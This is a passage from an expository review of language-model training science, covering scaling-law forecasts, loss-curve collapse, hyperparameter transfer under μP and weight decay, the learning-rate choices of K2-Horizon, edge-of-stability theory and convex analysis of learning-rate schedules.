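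Choshen and colleagues found that including losses from throughout training, except the very beginning, made forecasts considerably better than using only the final loss of each run. Researchers had often used only the final loss because they thought the learning-rate schedule made earlier values misleading. For the Pythia and OPT families, dropping losses from the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors of more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. Several small models were sometimes more useful than one large one, since a single unlucky run could distort a fit, and Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet".

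They also tested whether a developer could take the size constants from another model family and fit only the rest, which should work if families scale alike. In the OLMo family, this predicted the loss of a model with 7 billion weights to within 1%, using only runs of a model with 1 billion. For OPT's largest model, with 175 billion weights, the prediction was off by 37% when based on runs of a model with 8.7 billion weights, and by 15% when based on runs of one with 30 billion. Nothing in the fits indicated beforehand that OPT would behave so differently from OLMo.

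Outsiders can find such fits hard to judge. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey that Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, covered more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, but most left out details that another researcher would need to reproduce the result. The corrections to Chinchilla, for example, depended on data recovered from a chart and comments left in the paper's source files.

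The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model on more tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, while Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights was trained on about 1,875.

Such models differ greatly from the runs used to fit the original formula. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 per weight, from experiments that took 300 times less compute. The fits remained accurate well past the best ratio of tokens to weights, as long as the small runs had also gone past it.

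The training recipe and the range of sizes tested also limit these forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that cleaner text lowers the best number of tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, so projections from the smallest third of their measurements differed from projections from the largest third. A straight line fitted to small runs can't show a bend that starts at larger sizes.

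### Matching whole loss curves

In 2025 Qiu and colleagues found that the whole loss curve can be predictable, not just the final loss. They trained small models of several sizes on tasks such as predicting chess moves. For each model, they subtracted an estimate of the lowest possible loss from the loss at each step, divided the result by its value at the end of training, and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves nearly coincided, a result researchers call *collapse*. They differed by less than two runs of the same model do with different random seeds.

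A short calculation with the scaling law shows why collapse might happen. Suppose that α and β have the same value, p, which is nearly true of the corrected constants, and that every model gets r tokens per weight. With a constant learning rate, the loss partway through a run is about what a shorter run would have reached. After a fraction t of training, the loss above the floor is therefore A/N^p + B/(t·r·N)^p. Dividing by its value at the end, where t = 1, gives

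(A + B/(t·r)^p) / (A + B/r^p).

The model size N has dropped out, so models of different sizes follow the same curve if they are trained on the same number of tokens per weight. Models with different ratios should follow different curves.

Qiu and colleagues had used small models without weight decay. In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras tested whether collapse still occurs in realistic training, where developers change a model's width, depth, batch size and weight decay together. They found that it does, provided the models have the same learning-rate schedule, number of tokens per weight, and weight-decay timescale, which measures how long past updates keep their influence. Models from 111 million to 3.3 billion weights then followed roughly one curve, although the largest took about 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Meta's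 Llama 2 models did not meet these conditions, and their curves did not match.

Bergsma and colleagues support these conditions with a simplified model of how AdamW averages its updates, so this regularity has a fuller mechanistic explanation than the scaling law does. The explanation is still incomplete. For example, they got the closest match by dividing by the final loss without subtracting a floor, which the calculation above does not explain.

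Collapse can also help detect training problems. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-weight model in their Celerity family, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing its loss curve with a smaller model's showed that it had started to drift at about 60%, just after the job restarted on a different set of machines. Without this comparison, they might have blamed the data near the end. They reran the stretch where the drift began with different batch sizes and traced the problem to a numerical error in the code that computed the loss. The error appeared only when each machine processed certain amounts of text at a time. After they fixed it, the run followed the expected curve.

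The comparison showed when the problem began, but finding the cause took further experiments. A model can also depart from the curve when nothing is wrong with the training run. Some larger Celerity models did so late in training because their loss on the training text fell unusually fast, while their loss on fresh text stayed at the expected level.

Predictable curves also reduce the compute needed for tuning. A developer comparing several settings wants to stop bad runs early, but the run ahead a third of the way through may not be ahead at the end. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for the curve to models with 111 million weights and used it to project the final losses of unfinished runs. With these projections, they could choose a weight-decay setting practically as good as the best one after 30% of training at 1.7 billion weights, and after 10% at 3.3 billion. Picking the run currently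 ahead failed at 1.7 billion weights.

The largest public example so far is *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), in which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports that four models trained on the same collection of 22 trillion tokens had nearly identical normalized loss curves. Three were ordinary models with 3.7, 7 and 32 billion weights. The fourth had 36 billion but used only about 4 billion of them for each token. The match across such different designs is impressive, and normalization doesn't explain it, since dividing by the final loss forces the curves to agree only at the end.

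The K2 Team presents this as a large-scale test of the approach in *Scaling with Collapse*, but the models did not meet all of its conditions. They all trained on the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens per weight was about 680 for the model with 32 billion weights and about 5,800 for the one with 3.7 billion. The weight-decay timescale varied too. Perhaps the ratio of tokens to weights matters less when it is this high, because the loss falls early and then stays fairly flat in every run. Nobody would have expected so close a match from the published conditions, and the comparison came after the runs had finished.

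### Deriving the exponents from text

All these forecasts rely on exponents measured by training models. If developers could derive these exponents from theory instead, they could estimate the value of more data without first training a series of models on it.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why loss follows a power law. One is that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most common, and that loss follows a power law because the frequencies of the skills do. Another relates the exponent to the number of dimensions along which the data varies. Researchers have also found power laws with data that has no such structure built in, such as random walks on a network. Since quite different mechanisms produce a curve of the same shape, the shape alone can't show which is at work, and a theory has to predict the exponent too.

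*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the case in which only the amount of data limits the model. The theory relies on two properties of text. First, the relation between two tokens weakens with distance, roughly as 1/n^c for tokens n places apart. Second, the next token becomes easier to predict with more context, but each extra token of context helps less. After n tokens of context, the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as 1/n^g.

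The argument then takes three steps. In a dataset of P tokens, chance produces apparent relations with a strength of about 1/√P, so a model can learn from a real relation only if it is stronger than that. Setting 1/n^c equal to 1/√P gives the longest distance over which the model can learn anything, and this distance grows as P^(1/(2c)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of all the text within that distance, its remaining loss depends on what it would gain from looking further back. The loss above the floor should therefore shrink as

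1/P^(g/(2c)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, they measured g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Ten times as much data should therefore remove about 35% of the reducible loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. They trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, and the losses fell at about the predicted rates. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should change with the amount of data, and the measured curves collapsed onto one another as predicted.

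No one adjusted these exponents to fit the losses, so this is the closest anyone has come to replacing a fitted scaling law with a derived one. But the calculation still depends on trained models. There are far too many possible contexts to count directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the predictions of language models they had already trained on the same text. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that g is a property of the text, but a developer would still need at least one well-trained model to estimate it.

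The tests were also small. The largest datasets let the models use only a few tens of tokens of context, equivalent to a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 or more at a time. Cagnetta and colleagues do not know whether the same mechanism dominates at that scale. The theory also predicts only how fast the loss falls with more data. It does not predict the floor, the effect of model size or the height of the curve, so it could not have forecast Chinchilla's loss.

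The invented team could not tell from fitting whether its new optimizer would change the rate of improvement or only lower the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory suggests an answer. They propose that a broad class of deep networks may share the same exponent on a given text and differ only in the height of their curves. If so, any gain from switching between networks in the class would stay the same fraction of the reducible loss as the data increases. They have found an exception in artificial data with a simple nested structure, where convolutional networks improve faster than the theory predicts. It is unknown whether any network or training method can do the same on real language.

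## Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

Small training runs help forecast a large model's loss only if their settings are good. Porian and colleagues, for instance, had to tune the optimizer separately for each model size to get the right exponent. A developer can do that for small models but trains the full-size model only once, and so has to choose its learning rate without trying others at that size. The usual solution is *hyperparameter transfer*, tuning the settings on a small model and using them, directly or after a known rescaling, to train the large one.

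Copying a small model's learning rate unchanged to a larger model works badly. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used SGD to train simple image classifiers with 256 to 8,192 neurons in each hidden layer, a number called the *width*. The best learning rate for the widest network was about a tenth of the best for the narrowest. With the narrowest network's best rate, the widest performed very badly or failed to train. Transformers trained with Adam had the same problem, and some wide ones ended with a higher loss than narrower ones.

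### Why wider models need smaller steps

A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Before training, the weights are random and about half of them are negative, so most of the products cancel out. The sum of n such products is typically only about √n times the size of one product. Training programs therefore give the weights a starting size of about 1/√n. If the inputs have a size of about 1, h also has a size of about 1 at any width.

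Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, and the products stop canceling. With Adam, this happens as follows:

1. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, so every weight moves by about η, the learning rate, at each step.
2. The gradient for each weight is its input multiplied by a number that all the neuron's weights share. The sign of the input therefore determines which way the weight moves.
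3. When the network sees the same input again, the n changes all push h in the same direction. Each contributes about η, so h changes by about ηn.
4. To keep this change the same at every width, the developer has to make η proportional to 1/n.

The table shows this calculation for the narrowest and widest networks in the 2022 experiment, assuming Adam and a learning rate of 0.001 for the narrowest.

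| Width | Learning rate | Change in h after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.256 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 | 8.192 |
| 8,192 | 0.00003125 | 0.256 |

With an unchanged learning rate, a single step would change h by about eight times its original size. Dividing the rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, prevents this.

The rule applies only to layers that add up numbers across the width. The embedding layer only looks up a list of n numbers for each token, so its learning rate can stay the same. The last layer needs the 1/n rate and smaller starting weights. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens use information from one another, needs a further change. It computes a raw score, or *logit*, by multiplying two lists of d numbers item by item and adding the products. Developers usually divide this score by √d, which is right for unrelated lists. But training aligns the lists, so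 under the theory, developers should divide by d instead.

These rules, called *maximal update parametrization* (μP), depend on the optimizer. With SGD, the hidden layers' learning rate can stay the same as the network widens, because their gradients already shrink in proportion to 1/n. Adam's division removes this shrinkage, so the developer has to reduce the learning rate in proportion to 1/n instead.

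In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the 1/n rule exactly. They replace every hidden neuron with k identical copies and divide the weights between hidden layers by k. The k copies of each input together contribute as much as the original did alone, so the wide network computes the same function as the narrow one. For the two networks to stay equivalent during training, those weights have to move 1/k as far at each step, which with Adam means dividing their learning rate by k. The same argument requires multiplying AdamW's weight decay coefficient by k.

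A network widened with copied neurons is no better than the original. Extra width is useful only when the neurons differ from each other, and the proof doesn't show that the rescaled learning rate is still the best one in that case.

### From 40 million weights to 6.7 billion

In the 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues tested the rules on what were then large language models. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings, without further tuning, to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. They also tuned a model with 13 million weights and transferred the settings to BERT-large, an older language model with 350 million. Trained with these settings, BERT-large outperformed its original published results, and the tuning took about as much compute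 as pretraining it once.

Beating a published result is weak evidence for the rules, since the original developers may have chosen poor settings. Experiments that changed only the rules and the width provide better evidence. Under μP, the best learning rate for transformers stayed about the same as width increased, and wider models consistently did better. At width 8,192, the μP model beat a standard model tuned to its own best learning rate, because a single learning rate can't suit every layer.

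Many developers adopted the method. *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open models used versions of it, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest xAI used it too, and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4.

The method still requires a search on the small model, and Lavie and colleagues point out three limits. The small model has to train on the same dataset as the large one, which usually means far more text than is efficient for its size. It also can't be too small, though a width of about 500 is often enough. The transferred settings are not guaranteed to be the best, but in experiments they have usually been at least better than nearby alternatives.

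### Why the best rate settles so quickly

According to the theory behind μP, the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as width grows toward infinity. A developer with a small model needs the best rate to be close to that value already. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) points out that the theory doesn't establish how quickly this happens.

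They compare two quantities. One is how much loss a model of width n could still shed by becoming infinitely wide. The other is the penalty an infinitely wide model would pay for using the learning rate that is best at width n. They call transfer *fast* if the penalty shrinks faster than the remaining gain from width. Near the best learning rate, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so the penalty grows with the square of the error in the rate. If the remaining gain shrinks as 1/n^α and the error in the rate as 1/n^β, transfer is fast when

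β > α/2.

If doubling the width halves the remaining gain (α = 1), the error in the learning rate must shrink by more than 29% with each doubling. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is also the condition for tuning a small model to beat tuning the large one directly, given the same large computing budget. The theory guarantees only the borderline 29%, at which transfer has no such advantage.

They also built an example where transfer fails. A two-layer network trained under μP learned an artificial task in which the answer depended on only a few directions in the input. The best learning rate hardly changed up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped. Someone who had tuned at several smaller widths would have seen a stable optimum and reasonably expected it to hold at larger ones.

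Language models don't seem to behave like this. To explain why, Ghosh and colleagues split each layer's updates into the few directions that lowered the loss most and all the rest. In Llama-style transformers of increasing width, the leading directions accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The other directions contributed more in wider models, especially late in training. The researchers hypothesize that the leading directions largely determine the best learning rate. If so, the best rate for a small model should be close to the best rate for a larger one.

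This fits the measurements but remains a conjecture, and it depends on the data and the optimizer as well as on μP. The leading directions, for instance, mostly helped with easy examples and the rest with hard ones. A developer who changes the data or the optimizer can't be sure the same pattern will hold.

### The embedding layer

μP changes several things at once, so it may work for only some of the reasons its theory gives. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared it with a standard setup that lowers every layer's learning rate in proportion to 1/n. The two setups differ in four ways: the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalization layers' learning rate, the last layer's starting weights, and the scaling of attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations on transformers with widths from 128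 to 2,048, each trained on about 10 billion tokens.

The standard setup did better than its reputation suggests. Its best learning rate also stabilized as width increased, and its projected loss at large widths was only slightly worse than μP's. But training was unstable near the best rate, which made the results noisy. A formula fitted to them had about three times the error of the same formula fitted to μP's results.

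Raising the embedding layer's learning rate to μP's level was enough to fix this. With that change, the standard setup nearly matched μP on the study's three measures: the error of the fit, its robustness to a slightly wrong learning rate, and the projected loss. Lowering the embedding rate in μP brought the instability back. Timing also mattered. Lowering the rate early in a μP run still raised the final loss by 0.1 to 0.2, while raising it early in a standard run removed the instability.

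The derivation gives a reason to change the embedding layer's learning rate. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the standard setup would slow this layer by a factor of 32, although the layer doesn't add anything up across the width. But the derivation didn't predict that training one layer too slowly could destabilize the whole run, which surprised Kalra and Barkeshli.

The other three changes contributed little, though the attention scaling interacted with the rest. Changing it alone in either setup made transfer fragile. The experiments used one random seed per configuration and models of up to about a billion weights. They did not test the 1/n rule for hidden layers, because both setups used it.

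### What weight decay does later in training

Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer, but it now appears to be central to why the learning rate transfers.

At each step, the usual version of AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The contribution of any past update therefore fades, and after 1/(ηλ) steps about 37% of it is left. This number of steps is the *AdamW timescale*. Researchers often express it as a fraction of the whole run of T steps:

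τ = 1/(ηλT).

With a learning rate η of 0.0002 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, the timescale is 50,000 steps, half of a 100,000-step run. If the model becomes 32 times wider and the developer follows μP by dividing η by 32, the timescale grows to 1.6 million steps unless λ changes too. Several groups had found that learning rates transferred well only if they multiplied λ by the same factor, keeping ηλ constant. This is called *independent* weight decay.

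Kosson and colleagues explain why it is needed. They measure how much a training step changes a layer's output as a percentage of the output's current size. At the start of training, the updates line up with the inputs and the random weights don't, so a 1% change in the weights changes the output by a percentage that grows as √n, where n is the layer's width. This is the situation μP assumes. But in their Llama-style models, this difference in alignment soon disappeared, and a 1% change in the weights then changed the output by about 1% at any width.

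They give two reasons. First, as training goes on, the weights consist more and more of past updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as new updates do. Second, each update combines the effects of about a million tokens, while the layers are only a few thousand neurons wide. When the batch is that much larger than the width, the update's effect on a given token comes mostly from the other tokens in the batch, and the alignment in the derivation no longer holds.

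From then on, narrow and wide models need the same percentage change in their weights at each step. Once weight decay balances the growth caused by the updates, this percentage change is proportional to √(ηλ), so keeping ηλ constant keeps it the same at every width. If λ stays the same while η falls by a factor of 32, the wide model's percentage change is 5.7 times too small. In Ma and colleagues' network of copies, the narrow and wide networks also make equal percentage changes.

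On this account, μP's lower learning rate matters mainly early in training, when it acts as an extra warmup. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing μP's scaling with an exponential warmup. The learning rate transferred well in some of these runs, although μP was slightly more stable at high learning rates and the new warmup could need tuning. Lengthening the usual linear warmup instead did not work.

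This explanation may be compatible with the one based on the embedding layer, because each study held fixed the factor that the other found decisive. Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant in both of their setups, and Kosson and colleagues never slowed the embedding layer as the model widened. Both factors may therefore be necessary. The studies do disagree about how much weight decay matters, since Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay in their most stable setups.

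Neither study settles what to do when the amount of training text grows with the model. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, a model twice as wide has about four times as many weights and trains for four times as many steps. If ηλ stays constant, the timescale's share of the run falls to a quarter of what it was. Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay made transfer less robust under these conditions. Reducing ηλ in proportion to 1/n² kept the best learning rate steadier but did not fully solve the problem.

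### A derived rule against a fitted one

A developer can also skip the derivation, measure the best learning rate at several model sizes, and extend the trend to larger models. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

For the fitted rule, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion weights on about 120 billion tokens each, trying seven learning rates. They fitted a curve through the losses at each size to locate the best rate and projected the results to 500 billion tokens. This gave a rule of the form

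η ∝ N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many weights lowers the best learning rate by 40%, and ten times as much text lowers it by 55%. For the derived rule, they tuned the learning rate and starting weights of a 2-billion-weight model, then transferred them with a version of μP that also covered depth, weight decay and the length of training.

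They used each method to train a model with 4 billion weights and one with 12 billion, on 500 billion tokens. The fitted rule performed better at both sizes. After a final stage on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model trained with the fitted rule scored 43.51% on MMLU, compared with 42.23% for the μP version. On a similar test in Chinese, the scores were 42.81% and 40.58%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer architectures have removed some of the problems μP was meant to solve. Their models use *QK-norm*, which rescales the two lists of numbers in attention, the queries and keys, before multiplying them. Attention scores in the standard models did not grow sharply as the models widened. When they left QK-norm out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as the 2022 paper had described. They also searched for separate learning rates for four parts of the model and gained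 almost nothing over a single rate.

A fitted rule accounts for a change like QK-norm without anyone having to know about it, provided the small models have it too. That is an advantage over a derivation whose assumptions may be out of date. But a gap of one or two points is modest, and the fitted rule used measurements at four sizes, while μP used one. The result also depends on how well that particular combination of μP extensions works, so it is less clear evidence against the 1/n rule.

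### Depth, batch size and the length of training

The original theory covers only width, but developers also make models deeper, use larger batches and train for longer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines rules for all of these.

To carry learning rates over to deeper models, they shrink what each layer adds to the signal passing through the model, so that the total doesn't grow with the number of layers. In a model with four times as many layers, they multiply each layer's contribution by between one quarter and one half. Learning rates transferred at both ends of this range, and also when they removed QK-norm, although an earlier group had found that transfer got worse at one end.

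They start from the rule that Adam's learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. This rule comes from treating training as a continuous process with random noise. They extend it to weight decay, whose coefficient should grow by the same factor as the learning rate.

The rule for longer training has less theory behind it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that, with a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. They then proposed that longer training should reduce the noise in the continuous process and leave everything else the same, and further experiments supported this explanation. Zhou and colleagues' exponent of 0.35 for the amount of text is somewhat lower than the 0.5 this implies, but Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup, while Mlodozeniec and colleagues lowered it along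 a cosine curve.

To test the whole set of rules, they tuned a model with 50 million weights on 1.6 billion tokens. They tuned it twice, once with settings shared by the whole model and once with separate settings for 13 kinds of component, further adjusted by depth. At that size, the model with shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. They then transferred both sets to a model with 1.3 billion weights and 26 billion tokens, or 420 times the compute. The separate settings still gave a 27% speed-up over the shared ones.

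Both versions relied on transfer, so the 27% measures the value of tuning components separately, not the value of transfer. The result is good evidence that even a complicated set of settings can still work after a large increase in scale. It also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' finding that separate rates hardly help, perhaps because Zhou's team adjusted only learning rates, and for only four parts of the model. But the advantage was considerably smaller at the larger scale, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or large models benefit less.

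Theory did not help much in finding the settings to transfer. Some combinations of learning rates made training collapse, and the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations was too irregular for simple models to predict. Ordinary random search often failed. Making small random changes to the best settings found so far did work, but this is still trial and error, done on models small enough that each trial takes little compute.

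### The settings of K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* describes how the K2 Team chose learning rates for a family of six open models. The team tried various learning rates on small models and found that the best rate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of weights. They used this rule to guide the learning rates of all six models, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, counting only those active for each token.

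The model with 32 billion weights, for example, is about 8.5 times as large as the one with 3.7 billion. The rule divides the learning rate by the square root of 8.5, about 2.9, which lowers it from 0.0004 to 0.00014. The team used 0.00015.

At a fixed depth, the number of weights grows as the square of the width, so this is the same as the 1/n rule for hidden layers. The agreement is reassuring because one rule was measured and the other derived. However, the team lists only one peak learning rate for each model. If it applied to every layer, the larger models' embedding layers also had a lower learning rate, which Kalra and Barkeshli's results suggest is a mistake.

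The K2 Team tested whether adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model changes the best learning rate. They increased the number of experts from 4 to 128 in small models while keeping two active for each token. The best rate varied by about a factor of three but showed no trend, so they started from the same rate regardless of the number of experts. They set weight decay through the AdamW timescale, which they made a smaller fraction of the run for models with more training tokens per weight. The timescale was about 10% of the run for the 32-billion-weight model and 4% for the 3.7-billion-weight one.

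Batch size was harder to choose. For the largest model, the team first planned to use 67 million tokens per batch, close to what DeepSeek had used for a model trained on a similar amount of text. To test this plan on three small models, they used the rule that batch size should grow with the square root of the amount of training text, which gave batches of 1.4 to 2.1 million tokens. They trained each model at that batch size and at about half of it, trying nine learning rates at each size.

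The smaller batches lowered the training loss by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%, which should not have happened if the target and the rule were both right. The results were less clear on text held back from training, where the loss fell by 1.1% and 0.4% for two models and rose by 0.1% for the other. All three changes on this text are smaller than the 3.5% by which otherwise identical models can differ, according to Choshen and colleagues.

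The team halved the planned batch to 34 million tokens. They did not train the full model with the larger batch, so nobody knows whether the change helped.

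## Theories that predict the path of training

The K2 Team could measure which learning rates worked best without knowing how a learning rate affects a run during training. Two theories of optimization make numerical predictions about these effects. One predicts how the curvature of the loss around the weights changes as training proceeds, and the other predicts the shape of the loss curve.

### A limit on the learning rate

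Suppose a network had a single weight, x, and its loss were a simple bowl with its lowest point at zero:

L(x) = ½sx².

Here s is the curvature of the bowl. The gradient at x is sx, so one step of gradient descent moves the weight to

x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.01. If s is 50, the multiplier is 0.5 and the distance halves at every step. If s is 150, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step lands on the opposite side of the bowl, half as far out. If s is 200, the multiplier is −1 and the weight jumps back and forth forever. If s is 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than a hundred times as far from the bottom as it started.

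The threshold is s = 2/η. Over short distances, a real network's loss behaves much like a many-dimensional version of this function, with a separate curvature in each direction. The steps diverge if even one curvature is above the threshold, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, matters most. Many proofs that gradient descent works assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η.

### Training at the edge of stability

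Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that in real networks it usually doesn't. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 small images. They used *full-batch* training, in which every step uses the gradient over the whole dataset, so sampling adds no randomness. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, as the bowl calculation predicts. After about 215 steps the loss jumped.

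The loss came back down and kept falling unevenly, whereas in a true bowl it would have kept rising. Meanwhile, the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues named this state the *edge of stability*.

The level at which the sharpness settled depended on the learning rate η. Cutting the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run made the sharpness rise again until it reached the new threshold. In one common form of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, the threshold for a bowl-shaped loss becomes (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness settled there instead. The pattern appeared in eleven small image networks and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. The value 2/η was not fitted to these measurements and can be calculated from the learning rate before the run starts.

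A developer could avoid the threshold by taking very small steps, but training would be extremely slow. When the researchers trained VGG, a standard image network, with nearly infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 training steps, compared with 329 steps at a rate of 0.16.

They also tested an old rule that sets the learning rate at every step to one divided by the current sharpness, which would reach the bottom of a one-dimensional bowl in one step. It did much worse than a fixed rate that is too high according to the theory. The mathematics was correct for bowls but a poor guide to training networks, much like the convergence theorems in LeCun's story.

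### Why the weights don't fly apart

In 2021 nobody knew what kept these runs from diverging. Alex Damian and two coauthors worked out an explanation, *self-stabilization*, in 2023. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) builds on it.

The bowl calculation treats curvature as fixed, but in a network it changes as the weights move. Suppose the weights are swinging around a central point and are currently a distance x from it, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient where they are is approximately

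∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇L is the gradient at the central point, S is the sharpness there, and ∇S points in the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The middle term changes sign with every swing and produces the back-and-forth motion of the bowl. The last term keeps its sign, because x² is positive on both sides. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term makes every step lower the sharpness slightly, and swings twice as wide lower it four times as fast. The result is a cycle:

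1. The sharpness rises past 2/η.
2. The swings grow.
3. The wide swings push the sharpness back below 2/η.
4. The swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

Often several directions are at the threshold together. Their swings then interact and can become chaotic, which makes them very hard to predict step by step. Cohen and colleagues predict the smoothed path instead, which they call the *central flow*. If only one direction is unstable, the derivation is short. Averaged over many swings, the middle term disappears and x² becomes its average, σ². The smoothed weights w therefore follow

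dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The remaining unknown is σ². Since the sharpness stays at 2/η, the swings must be just large enough to cancel the rise that the loss gradient alone would cause. This condition gives

σ² = 2(−∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖².

The formula contains no fitted constants. The researchers tested the general version on six architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, using small image and sorting tasks. In most cases the real weights stayed close to the predicted path, while the usual continuous approximation drifted away from them once the sharpness reached the threshold. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the average size of the erratic-looking swings.

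They derived another flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, and used it to find out what the swings contribute. Training slowed when they removed the sharpness-lowering term, because the weights entered sharper regions, where RMSProp takes smaller steps.

### What the mechanism leaves out

A central flow can't replace a training run, because calculating it takes far more computation than training does. The calculation starts from the network's actual weights and recomputes gradients, curvatures and changes in curvature all along the path. The central flow is a demanding test of the explanation, but the threshold is still the prediction that someone could use in advance.

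Even that prediction holds only for full-batch training. Language models train on random batches, and in 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't always settle under those conditions. They also could not calculate its level from the settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep sharpness lower, so a similar effect may occur in random-batch training.

The central flows also do not cover momentum, and they become less accurate at high learning rates, in networks whose activation functions bend abruptly, and after large loss spikes, which are also a problem in production runs. They work less well with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than with squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. They expect the approximation to hold in bigger networks, where others have also seen the edge of stability, but they lacked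 the resources to test it.

Exceeding the threshold of 2/η isn't a reliable warning sign either. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer in which several curvatures were 5% to 14% above 2/η, while the curvature along the actual step equaled 2/η. A developer who stopped every run that exceeded the threshold would have stopped this one unnecessarily.

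The largest gap is that nobody can explain why the sharpness rises. The theory takes the rise as given and predicts where it will end. In experiments, the sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, but no one has derived this from the architecture and the data. Until someone does, a developer choosing between two architectures can learn little from the edge of stability.

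### Learning-rate schedules and convex functions

The other theory concerns the *schedule*, the way the learning rate changes over a run. Many developers lower the rate along a cosine curve. A newer schedule, *warmup-stable-decay*, holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a *cooldown*, often over the last fifth. Developers found by experiment that this schedule works about as well as the cosine curve, and that the loss drops suddenly when the cooldown begins.

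*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reproduced both findings with mathematics that applies to convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.

The simplest case is a constant learning rate. Let w* be the best possible weights, D the distance from the starting weights to w*, and G a limit on the size of the gradient g. Each step changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

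‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η g·(w(t) − w*) + η²‖g‖².

If the loss is convex, g·(w(t) − w*) is on average at least as large as the *excess loss*, the amount by which the current loss exceeds the minimum. A high excess loss therefore means a large move toward w*. The squared distance starts at D² and can't go below zero, which limits how much excess loss can build up over the run. After T steps, the average excess loss is at most

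D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

A higher learning rate reduces the first term, which comes from starting far from the best weights, but increases the second, which comes from imprecise steps. The two terms are equal when η = D/(G√T). A run four times as long should therefore use half the learning rate, and its limit on the excess loss is also half as large.

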